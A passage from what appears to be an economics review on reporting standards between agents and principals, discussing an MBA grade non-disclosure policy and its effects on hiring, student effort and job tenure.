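Most of these field studies examine changes in who may decide, while the form of the agent's report stays the same. The hiring test comes closest to changing the report, because it adds a standardised score, but the finding about exceptions concerns whether managers followed that score. None of the studies tests whether a regional manager would tell headquarters more if he had to complete a checklist.

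Some business schools forbid students to reveal their grades to employers, which is closer to that experiment. Bertomeu mentions this policy as a way of moving communication towards interviews and recommendations. *Making the Grade (But Not Disclosing It)* (Floyd and colleagues, 2024) studies it in highly ranked MBA programmes.

Under the policy, students with better grades had less of an advantage in getting jobs at the most desirable employers. This suggests that interviews and recommendations did not fully replace grades as a source of information. Students also put about 5 per cent less effort into their courses. They took harder courses and joined more activities outside class, which could still show employers their ability. After graduating, they left their first employer sooner.

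The shorter stays are consistent with employers and graduates having become worse at finding a good match, but students who spent more time on clubs and contacts may also find it easier to change jobs. The change in effort makes the comparison harder to interpret. In the capacity model, the quality of a site is the same however the manager reports it, whereas these students changed what they learned once employers could no longer see their grades. A school might even accept the loss of information for the sake of the harder courses.

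The policy also tests only one part of a reporting standard, the choice to disclose or withhold. Teachers set the grade, so a student can hide it but cannot honestly report a better one. Similarly, agents in Lizzeri and colleagues' experiment could leave a report blank but could not name the wrong colour. A manager who completes his own checklist can also inflate the score and bear the penalty, and we cannot learn from withheld grades how often he would do so.
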